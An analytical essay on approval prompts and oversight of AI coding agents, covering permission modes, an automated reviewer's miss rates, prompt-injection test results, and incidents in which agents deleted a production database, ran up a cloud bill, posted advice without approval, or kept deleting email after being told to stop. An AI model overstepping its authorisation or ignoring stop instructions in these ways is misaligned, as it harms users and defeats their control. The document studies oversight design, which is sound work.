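Models themselves vary a good deal in how much protection they provide. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, tested agents on material containing an attacker's hidden instructions. With permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered only attacks by outsiders, so they don't measure how often either company's models would overreach on their own.

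Isolation can also weaken over time. Anthropic notes that anything that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks it. A developer may start with a sealed container, then give the agent a password so it can fetch code, and keep using bypass mode because it was safe the day before.

Anthropic's usage figures don't show how many of the 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode ran in containers and how many ran on laptops with stored passwords. Developers say isolation makes them more willing to grant permissions, so some of these sessions were probably quite safe. To find out how many, Anthropic would have to record whether each session was isolated and what the agent could reach from it.

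Employers can block some of these workarounds. Claude Code lets administrators disable bypass mode, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a setting that requires Codex to stay inside its sandbox. But disabling bypass mode doesn't remove a rule that allows every Python command. Claude Code ignores such rules in auto mode and applies them again when the developer switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to check delicate production work by hand may therefore see no prompt when the agent runs a Python script.

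## Does handing the step back lower the risk or move it?

Suppose a developer pastes in an agent's command and deletes a database table that the monthly billing job still needs. The company loses the same data as if the agent had run the command. But the logs now record the deletion under the developer's account, so a manager will probably ask the developer to explain. The harm may fall on someone else, such as the employer or the customers who get wrong invoices.

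Handing a step back can change how likely harm is, who seems to have caused it, and who bears the loss, and any of these can change without the others. If a developer would run any command the agent proposed, a database table is as likely to be deleted as if the agent ran the command itself, and the only difference is that the logs name the developer instead of the agent.

### Harm in real sessions

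The most direct evidence on harm in ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

On Anthropic's scale of harm, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. "Serious" meant 7 or above, but manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

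These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. There could be more harm in auto mode, even with the same percentages, if the systems flagged more sessions in that mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
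| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 96 |

The ranking reverses if the systems flag auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. That could happen, because agents in auto mode work longer without interruption and so have more chances to set off a flag in each session.

The percentages can also be read in Anthropic's favour. If its systems flag a session whenever the agent attempts something dangerous, whether or not anyone stops it, then the flagged sessions in both modes contain similar attempts, and the percentages show roughly how often nothing stopped them. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag, so it is hard to tell which reading is right.

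Users' choice of mode also distorts the comparison. A team that follows Anthropic's advice to keep human review for sensitive work uses manual approval where a mistake can score 7 or more. Even with excellent reviewers, it could show more serious harm in those sessions than in the auto-mode sessions where it edits test code.

The 6.3% figure for harm under manual approval may include commands that no one was asked to approve, so it isn't a count of bad approvals. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands, and a harmful command that matched a rule would have run without a prompt.

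For these reasons, the size of the gap deserves little weight. The comparison also leaves out people who had no check at all, so it can't show how much harm approval prevents.

### A cloud bill of $6,531

In May 2026, an account that introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet. Its user wanted an index of the network. The agent said it could not write code in the project's repositories without its user's explicit permission, and a member told it to ask. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the original report of the incident.

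The agent later published a plan to scan the network from five large Amazon servers with 48 processors each. Lebedel writes in *Why Human-in-the-Loop Fails as an AI Agent Guardrail* that the agent then stopped and asked its operator to confirm. The operator replied, "continue immediately without delay."

About a day later, the operator noticed charges on a credit card and shut the agent down. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later cut to $1,894. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the DN42 community estimated a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

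Lebedel presents this as what happens to human review once people have answered too many prompts. That may be the cause, but nobody has shown how many prompts the operator had seen. The agent had mentioned that its AWS access would expire the following week, so the operator may just have been in a hurry. Lebedel's company sells a way to control agents' credentials, which the article recommends as the remedy.

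It isn't clear how much of the bill the operator had approved. The operator later blamed the agent for repeatedly deploying the same template, which duplicated the servers and other equipment. Someone who read the plan carefully could have objected to five huge servers, but might not have foreseen the copies. A prompt before each deployment might have revealed them.

Kelly, who writes for the agent-security company Waxell, notes that the story rests entirely on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own reports, because outsiders can't readily check the underlying records. I'm therefore cautious about the exact sequence of events. I wouldn't use this case as evidence of how often people approve bad plans, but it illustrates how someone who approves a plan can let through costs that the plan didn't mention.

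### A developer who took the commands back

Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes losing the database behind an online course platform in February 2026. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform records the systems it manages in a state file. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the file on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if none of the systems existed and started to build them all again.

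He caught this mistake. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls seeing that the agent needed to create a hundred resources when he expected five or six. But he had turned off the approval prompts, so the agent was already creating them when he stopped it.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform, and he didn't notice. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. That seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead.

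The command deleted the database and its automatic backups. AWS still had a hidden copy and restored it after 24 hours. Since then, Grigorev has reviewed every Terraform plan and run every destructive action himself.

That rule might not have saved the database. Grigorev says that working by hand, he would never have put the production state file in that folder and then run the command, because he knows exactly what it does. He is probably right, but he is describing doing the whole task himself. If the agent had still replaced the file and then printed `terraform destroy` for him to paste, he would have had the same false belief about what it would delete.

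The other half of his rule looks more useful. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for a yes, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the destructive command ran with automatic approval. A list that included the live database would have contradicted what he believed, just as the hundred resources had earlier that evening, and he had noticed that discrepancy.

### What a pause does if nobody reads

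There is a good case for handing steps back even if no one catches a mistake. The easiest way to judge that case is to imagine a developer who runs whatever the agent proposes without reading it.

One advantage of handing the step back is that the agent doesn't need to hold the passwords or keys for it. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole access keys from one of its servers. No agent had misbehaved in that case, but an agent that holds such keys is one more place to steal them from. An agent without the keys also can't use them without the developer's knowledge.

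Our careless developer keeps both of those protections but loses protection against any bad step the agent openly proposes, because the developer runs it with their own permissions. An approval prompt usually gives less protection to begin with, since the agent already holds the credentials and the prompt only delays their use.

A step that the user has to run also can't happen while they are asleep. Suppose an agent wants to deploy a template every five minutes. Left alone, it will do this 288 times a day. If a developer has to paste in each command and works with the agent for two hours, it will happen 24 times, even if they never read the commands. In a case like DN42, that could remove most of the bill. But it wouldn't prevent a single command from deleting a database, because the developer would run that command as soon as they returned.

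The slower pace helps in much the same way. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at more than 450 files a second. People approve commands rather than individual files, so one pasted command can delete a folder as quickly as an agent can. A slower pace mainly limits damage that builds up over many separate steps, such as a series of unwanted emails or purchases.

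Handing the step back can also give the developer time to notice that something has gone wrong, if the evidence arrives soon enough. According to InfoQ, AWS records the launch of a server within minutes, but its cost can take a day to appear in the billing data. A developer might therefore notice the duplicate servers by checking the list of running servers between steps, but not by watching the bill.

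Finally, the person may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a customer demonstration starts in ten minutes. They can use that knowledge without checking the agent's reasoning, but they have to notice what the step is, so the developer who runs everything adds nothing here. People also don't always know better than the agent. Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new project separate from the old one, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

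All these benefits require software that makes the agent stop, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to wait. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Claude Code's auto mode enforces a stop of this kind for actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Anthropic designed the automated reviewer never to approve them. A user who still wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This usefully prevents the agent from leaking a password on its own, but the user can still leak it if the agent persuades them that the upload is necessary.

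### Who gets the blame

Meta's response to a 2026 incident shows how much can depend on who carried out the last step. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes an engineer who used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on the company forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours other employees could access company and user data they were not authorised to see.

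A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action" beyond answering a question. The spokesperson said the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. The spokesperson also pointed to a footer disclaimer that the answer came from a bot.

That may all be true, but the agent's wrong answer isn't a minor part of the incident just because a person did the rest. If the agent had made the same change itself, the employees would have had the same access to the data, but Meta would have had a much harder time saying that the agent took no action.

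Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person in this kind of situation a "moral crumple zone": someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

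The idea fits some handed-back steps better than others. Ana, who pastes in a command that the agent tested in a different terminal, has little reason to suspect that it will behave differently in hers, so blaming her would be rather harsh. The DN42 operator deserves less sympathy, because they gave an agent full access to a cloud account and told it to hurry. Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, and he had after all rejected its advice and switched off the prompts. A fair test is whether the person could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort, and someone who carried out the final step may not have been able to.

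Companies can also blame a person when the agent carried out the step. In December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their spending failed in one region. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and re-create an environment. Amazon called the report inaccurate and blamed "user error", meaning that someone had misconfigured the access controls.

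Amazon also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the error, but objected that in this case no person had. Both explanations can be true, since someone can give an agent too much access and the agent can then use it badly. The explanation a company emphasises affects what it fixes. Amazon's additional safeguards included mandatory peer review for production access, which relies on another person to catch the mistake.

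Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and by shifting responsibility from the institutions that chose the algorithms to the staff who operate them. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

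A developer who picks a coding agent can choose another tool, unlike someone whose benefits depend on a government algorithm. But an employee whose company requires a particular agent can't always switch. Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable in both settings. By that standard, a company that counts approval prompts as a safeguard would have to know roughly what share of bad steps its own staff stop.

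### Does being answerable make people check?

A reasonable reply to Elish and Green is that people may take more care because they will have to answer for the result. If so, moving responsibility to the developer would also lower the chance of harm.

Some experiments support this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

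In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. They may already have been more careful people, in which case an employer couldn't get the same result by telling everyone they are responsible.

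What people expect to answer for also seems to matter. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people know before they decide that they will have to explain how they reached the decision, to someone whose opinion they can't guess. People who learn afterwards that they are responsible are more likely to defend what they did.

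Most approval prompts create the less useful kind of accountability. A company may log every approval, but if nobody reads the log until a database is lost, a developer can approve thousands of steps without having to explain any of them. Developers have reason to worry about finishing late much more often. Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, knew that someone was evaluating them, but they had signed up for a coding study and probably expected to answer for their code.

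This makes me doubt that blame alone improves safety much. A manager who asked a developer to explain a few approvals each week might get better results than one who waits for an accident, though I don't know of an experiment that tests this with coding agents.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

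Awareness is a modest requirement. The students in the space-capsule experiment knew their aid could be wrong and had been told to check it, yet 18 of 42 followed its wrong diagnosis. Article 14 requires verification in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

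These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. The law firm Cooley says the EU published that law on July 24, nine days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new schedule covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. According to VdA, another law firm, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

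Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the prompts described here, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants and deciding who gets credit. An agent that ranks applicants would normally count, but one that asks a developer whether it may delete a table usually would not.

### Who pays

For most users, the contract with the agent's maker matters more. OpenAI's consumer terms of use that took effect in December 2024 required users to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate. That wording fits very well when the user pastes a command into a terminal, but less well when the agent takes an action itself after the user approves it.

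The same terms limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription could recover at most $240, which would cover less than 4% of a $6,531 cloud bill. The limit was the same whether or not the user had read the command.

In the DN42 case, AWS waived about $4,600 of the bill and left the operator to pay the rest. The operator asked the network's members for donations and, according to InfoQ, concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

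Grigorev's direct cost was an AWS support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. The students, none of whom had agreed to let an agent access their records, had more to lose. Grigorev was already working out how to rescue the course in progress, but the records of older courses would have been lost permanently if AWS had not kept a copy.

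## Which designs get people to check?

Users can feel in control of an agent without stopping its mistakes. Participants in Yan's experiment reported feeling similarly in control under all three permission designs, although those who wrote standing rules stopped much less overreach than those who saw every action. A design that people like may therefore not improve safety. It is better to judge a design by whether it helps people stop more bad steps without refusing many more good ones.

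### Fewer, larger decisions

Claude Code's users clearly engage more with plans than with single requests, rejecting 39% of plans and only 3% of requests. Asking people about plans instead might therefore help, but many of the plan rejections may be matters of preference, and users could still accept every dangerous plan. A plan can also omit the detail that makes a step dangerous. For example, "Remove the unused table" sounds sensible whether the agent is connected to a test copy or to the live database.

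*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI agent's plans. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent's plans were good for three tasks and flawed for the other three. At least 75% of each group judged correctly whether to trust the good plans, but no more than 27% of any group did so for the flawed ones. About half the participants could edit the plans, and 104 of those 121 people edited at least one, but being able to edit a plan did not reliably improve their judgement of it.

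Editing helped in one task, where the plan had combined two actions into one step, so the agent left out a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right outcome, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But people also edited good plans, and on average made them slightly worse. Some of the 39% of plans that Claude Code's users reject may be good ones too, though developers may well judge plans better, because they know their own projects better than these participants knew their invented errands. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous step in some plans, as it did with single commands.

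Another way to ask less often is to let the agent take several steps before the person checks its progress. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for choosing where to put these checks. It uses the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time people spend confirming the work, finding a mistake and waiting for the agent to redo it. They assume that a mistake spoils every later step, so the agent must redo everything from that point.

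One of their tasks, filling a shopping cart, shows the trade-off. It had eight steps. The agent got each one right 87.5% of the time and took 20 seconds to redo a step. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, the average number of steps to redo after a stretch of *n* steps is

*n* − (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ).

With one check at the end, *n* is 8 and the agent has to redo about 3.4 steps on average, which takes 68 seconds. With another check halfway, it redoes about 1.1 steps in each half, or 44 seconds in total. The extra check therefore saves about 24 seconds of waiting, and also some of the time spent looking for the mistake. It is worth adding if it takes less time than that. (This simple version ignores any new mistakes the agent makes while redoing the work.)

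The full model makes this comparison for every possible set of checks. It starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. At each earlier point, it uses the results for later points to calculate which next check gives the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. Checks are closer together when the agent is less reliable or redoing a step takes longer.

Zhou and colleagues tried this with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. People finished 13.54% faster with the model's checks than with a single check at the end (229 seconds against 265), and 81% preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came when the mistake was early in the task, and the checks then cut the total time by about 29%. When the mistake came late, the checks added 4.5% to the total time.

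The experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show that the checks help people detect danger. The model assumes that a person who checks always recognises a mistake, but in the researchers' preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. The model also can't handle a deleted database with no backup, because redoing the work wouldn't restore it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

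*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking too often can reduce oversight overall, because each extra request tires the reviewer. That would fit the decline among Anthropic's testers, but the paper only simulates the effect and leaves testing it on real reviewers to future work.

### Showing what a step will do

Some dangerous steps look harmless in a prompt however carefully someone reads it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

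The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
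| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt quoted the user's instruction and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide for themselves whether that broke the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence also seems to have helped a little, but with 20 people per group, the effect could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with each layout.

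The better prompts also took about twice as long to read. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and average reading times matched the medians, people would spend about 10 hours reading short descriptions for each dangerous step they stopped, or about 12 hours reading consequence statements. Consequence statements would help people stop many more dangerous steps, but because of the extra reading, they make most sense for requests that have a fair chance of being dangerous. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to read. After a few hundred harmless consequence statements, they might well start to skip those too.

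Hossain and colleagues based their statements only on a record of what the agent had done, not on the agent's account. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* instead recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences. Reasoning can help reviewers spot a misunderstanding, but it can also lead them to make the same mistake. The record is the safer basis for a prompt because it lets people check the step without relying on the agent's account.

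A simple way to show consequences is a preview, or dry run, which lists what a command would change without changing anything. A preview of Ana's deletion command would have listed folders from all over her computer, so she could have seen that something was wrong without understanding variables. An unexpectedly long list similarly alerted Grigorev to his first mistake. But a preview shows only direct effects. It would list the old database table, but not the billing job that reads it. The result can also change between the preview and the real run, so the software should ask again if the action's details change after approval, as Hossain and colleagues propose.

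A prompt could also say whether the user can undo the step. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, people seemed to want a confirmation when an action was irreversible or visible to others, though the study couldn't separate those two features. High stakes alone did not make them want one. These findings help a designer decide when to ask, but they don't show that people would catch more mistakes if the prompt said "this cannot be undone".

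Interrupting people can help if the problem is then easy to check. In HAT-Lab, the alert that halted the work raised the share of attacks people noticed to 25% overall, but its effect varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Noticed with one notice at the start | Noticed with an alert that halted the work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
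| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person can see at a glance that a cover letter is poor, but has to compare prices to find out that an agent has inflated one. This is plausible, though the groups were small. The paper gives two sizes for the group that saw the alert, 99 and 60. The percentages fit the smaller number, which means that about 20 people did each task and 15% is three people. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output looked suspicious, so a real product would first need software to detect suspicious output.

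Warnings and clearer displays can backfire by making people feel safe. Some of Li and colleagues' participants took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected, and people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned view of an agent's past steps. With it, people checked the work slightly faster and became noticeably more confident in their answers. Hossain and colleagues cite this result as a case of false confidence.

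### Making people think before they answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people reviewing an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before the review, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and a second answered "what if" questions about how changing a step would affect the result. A third group got both kinds of questions, and a fourth got neither.

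Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and they didn't add to people's mental load. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse.

Before deleting the old database table, a developer might be asked, "What would have to be true for nothing to need this table?" Trying to answer might make them think of the scheduled jobs. Such questions could help with the problem in *Looks Fine to Me*, where many programmers made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. But nobody in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment was approving commands, and a developer who saw the same question fifty times a day would probably learn to type anything to dismiss it.

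Another option is to test whether the person understands the step. Sabri's pilot study in high school computer science classes has students predict what the agent will do or answer questions the agent has written. Sabri plants errors such as changed settings and misleading summaries, then counts how often students catch them and how often they object to requests without errors. Those are the right things to measure, but the abstract gives no results. The study also examines whether a compromised agent could use its own questions to mislead people. That possibility is a good reason to have other software write the questions.

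Writing the questions automatically looks feasible. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) used a language model to generate questions about code people had just written with AI help. The researchers checked the questions that asked people to recall parts of their code or identify a snippet, and found that 98% to 100% were valid. On three of the four types of question, people who had worked with a coding agent understood their code less well than those who had used a chatbot. A test might therefore expose gaps in understanding, but it wouldn't necessarily expose a bad command. A developer can correctly answer that a command deletes the old table and still not know that the billing job needs it.

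Practice with failures has better evidence behind it, but also a clear limit. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 23 engineering students use a version of the spacecraft simulator. They warned all the students that the automated aid could fail. During training, about half the students also saw it fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults.

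In the main session, the aid again failed to report a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen such a failure in training. At the second unreported fault, the rates were nearly equal (22% and 18%), presumably because the warned students had now also seen the aid miss one. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had seen the aid miss faults in training did no better than the others, because they had learned to look for faults it didn't report but not to question its diagnoses.

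An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch more closely when the aid reported nothing. A company that trains its developers with planted deletion commands should therefore not expect them to get better at spotting misleading summaries or warnings the agent left out, unless the training includes those too.

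These studies don't show how long the effects of such training last. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training. In HAT-Lab, more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody checked whether they were.

### Letting a model review first

The software that wrote Hossain and colleagues' consequence statements could also block actions by itself. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. With blocking turned on, the share of runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The software needs the user to have stated a restriction it can enforce, such as "summary totals only".

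According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode has to infer what the user has authorised in most cases.

1. Software scans what Claude reads, such as web pages and the output of commands, for instructions planted by an attacker. If something looks suspicious, it adds a warning for Claude.
2. Claude proposes an action. Claude Code immediately runs actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user's narrow allow rules cover.
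3. It also runs edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review them later with version control, a system that keeps earlier versions of files.
4. A reviewing model examines everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
5. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision.
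6. If the decision is still to block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job.

The reviewer has no access to what Claude has read, and it treats anything the user hasn't asked for as unauthorised. In one case inside Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked the assignment because the role gave more access than the user wanted.

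Claude Code returns control to the user after repeated blocks, which may mean the agent is confused or compromised. If no user is present, it ends the run instead. Claude can also ask the user directly after a single block.

For most actions, the reviewer has to judge whether the user's words amount to permission, and it sometimes judges wrongly. Auto mode bans sending code or passwords to an outside destination whatever the user says, so a misread message can't lead to a leaked password. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode. Employers can add other bans that apply even if an employee asks for the action.

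The 17% miss rate Anthropic reported in March 2026 is based on only 52 real cases of overreach, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

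By August, the reviewer's miss rate on a different test had fallen from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of these unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The 7% doesn't update the 17%, though, because the 17% came from a test of an agent's honest attempts to be helpful, not deliberate, artificial attacks.

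On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode beyond programmers, making it the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except those configured for American health-privacy rules, which still started with manual approval.

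Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes by hand, which suits those who will read each command and look up what it affects. But a developer who switches to manual approval and reviews as the company's 1,053 testers did would miss most of the dangerous commands, while the model would have caught most of them. The advice would be safer if people could require both the model's approval and their own for production changes.

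### Steps that need no approval

A person doesn't need to approve a step that can't do lasting harm. Isolation prevents such harm by limiting what the agent can reach, and running commands in a sandbox removes most of Claude Code's approval prompts. Making steps reversible also helps. If an agent moves files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or copies a database before changing it, the user can repair a mistake after the fact. The mistake may also be easier to find by then, because it is much easier to notice that a billing job has stopped working than to see that it is about to.

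Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it. The user can also undo it afterwards. Yan didn't test this, and it would suit only actions that someone can reverse. No one can take back an email that the recipient has read or a password that has leaked. The agent must also be unable to destroy the means of recovery. Grigorev had automatic backups, but the command that deleted his database deleted them too.

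These measures could make the remaining prompts harder to answer. Once software has dealt with the harmless, reversible and obviously dangerous steps, people get the ambiguous ones, and may have to judge them without following the agent's work. Some evidence supports this worry. In Yan's experiment, filtering out harmless actions didn't help people stop more of the overreach, and Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands that its reviewer had missed than on those it had caught.

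But what is harder for a model isn't always harder for the user. A user knows whether "clean up the PR" included permission to overwrite the shared history. Currently, when the reviewer wrongly infers consent, it lets the action through without asking. It could instead ask whenever it recognises a serious danger and the user hasn't named the action. That would bring back some prompts, and Anthropic says the drawbacks of the fixes it has tried for this problem outweighed the benefits. But the user could answer these prompts without investigating anything.

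People would still need to investigate other questions, such as whether anything uses the old table. They would have time to do so if there were few prompts. Reading 1,000 consequence statements at 33 seconds each takes more than nine hours, while reading 20 takes 11 minutes and leaves time for a preview or a search of the scheduled jobs. Whether people would use that time to check is unknown, because the experiments with fuller prompts and forcing questions did not test anyone over weeks of work in which nearly every request was safe.
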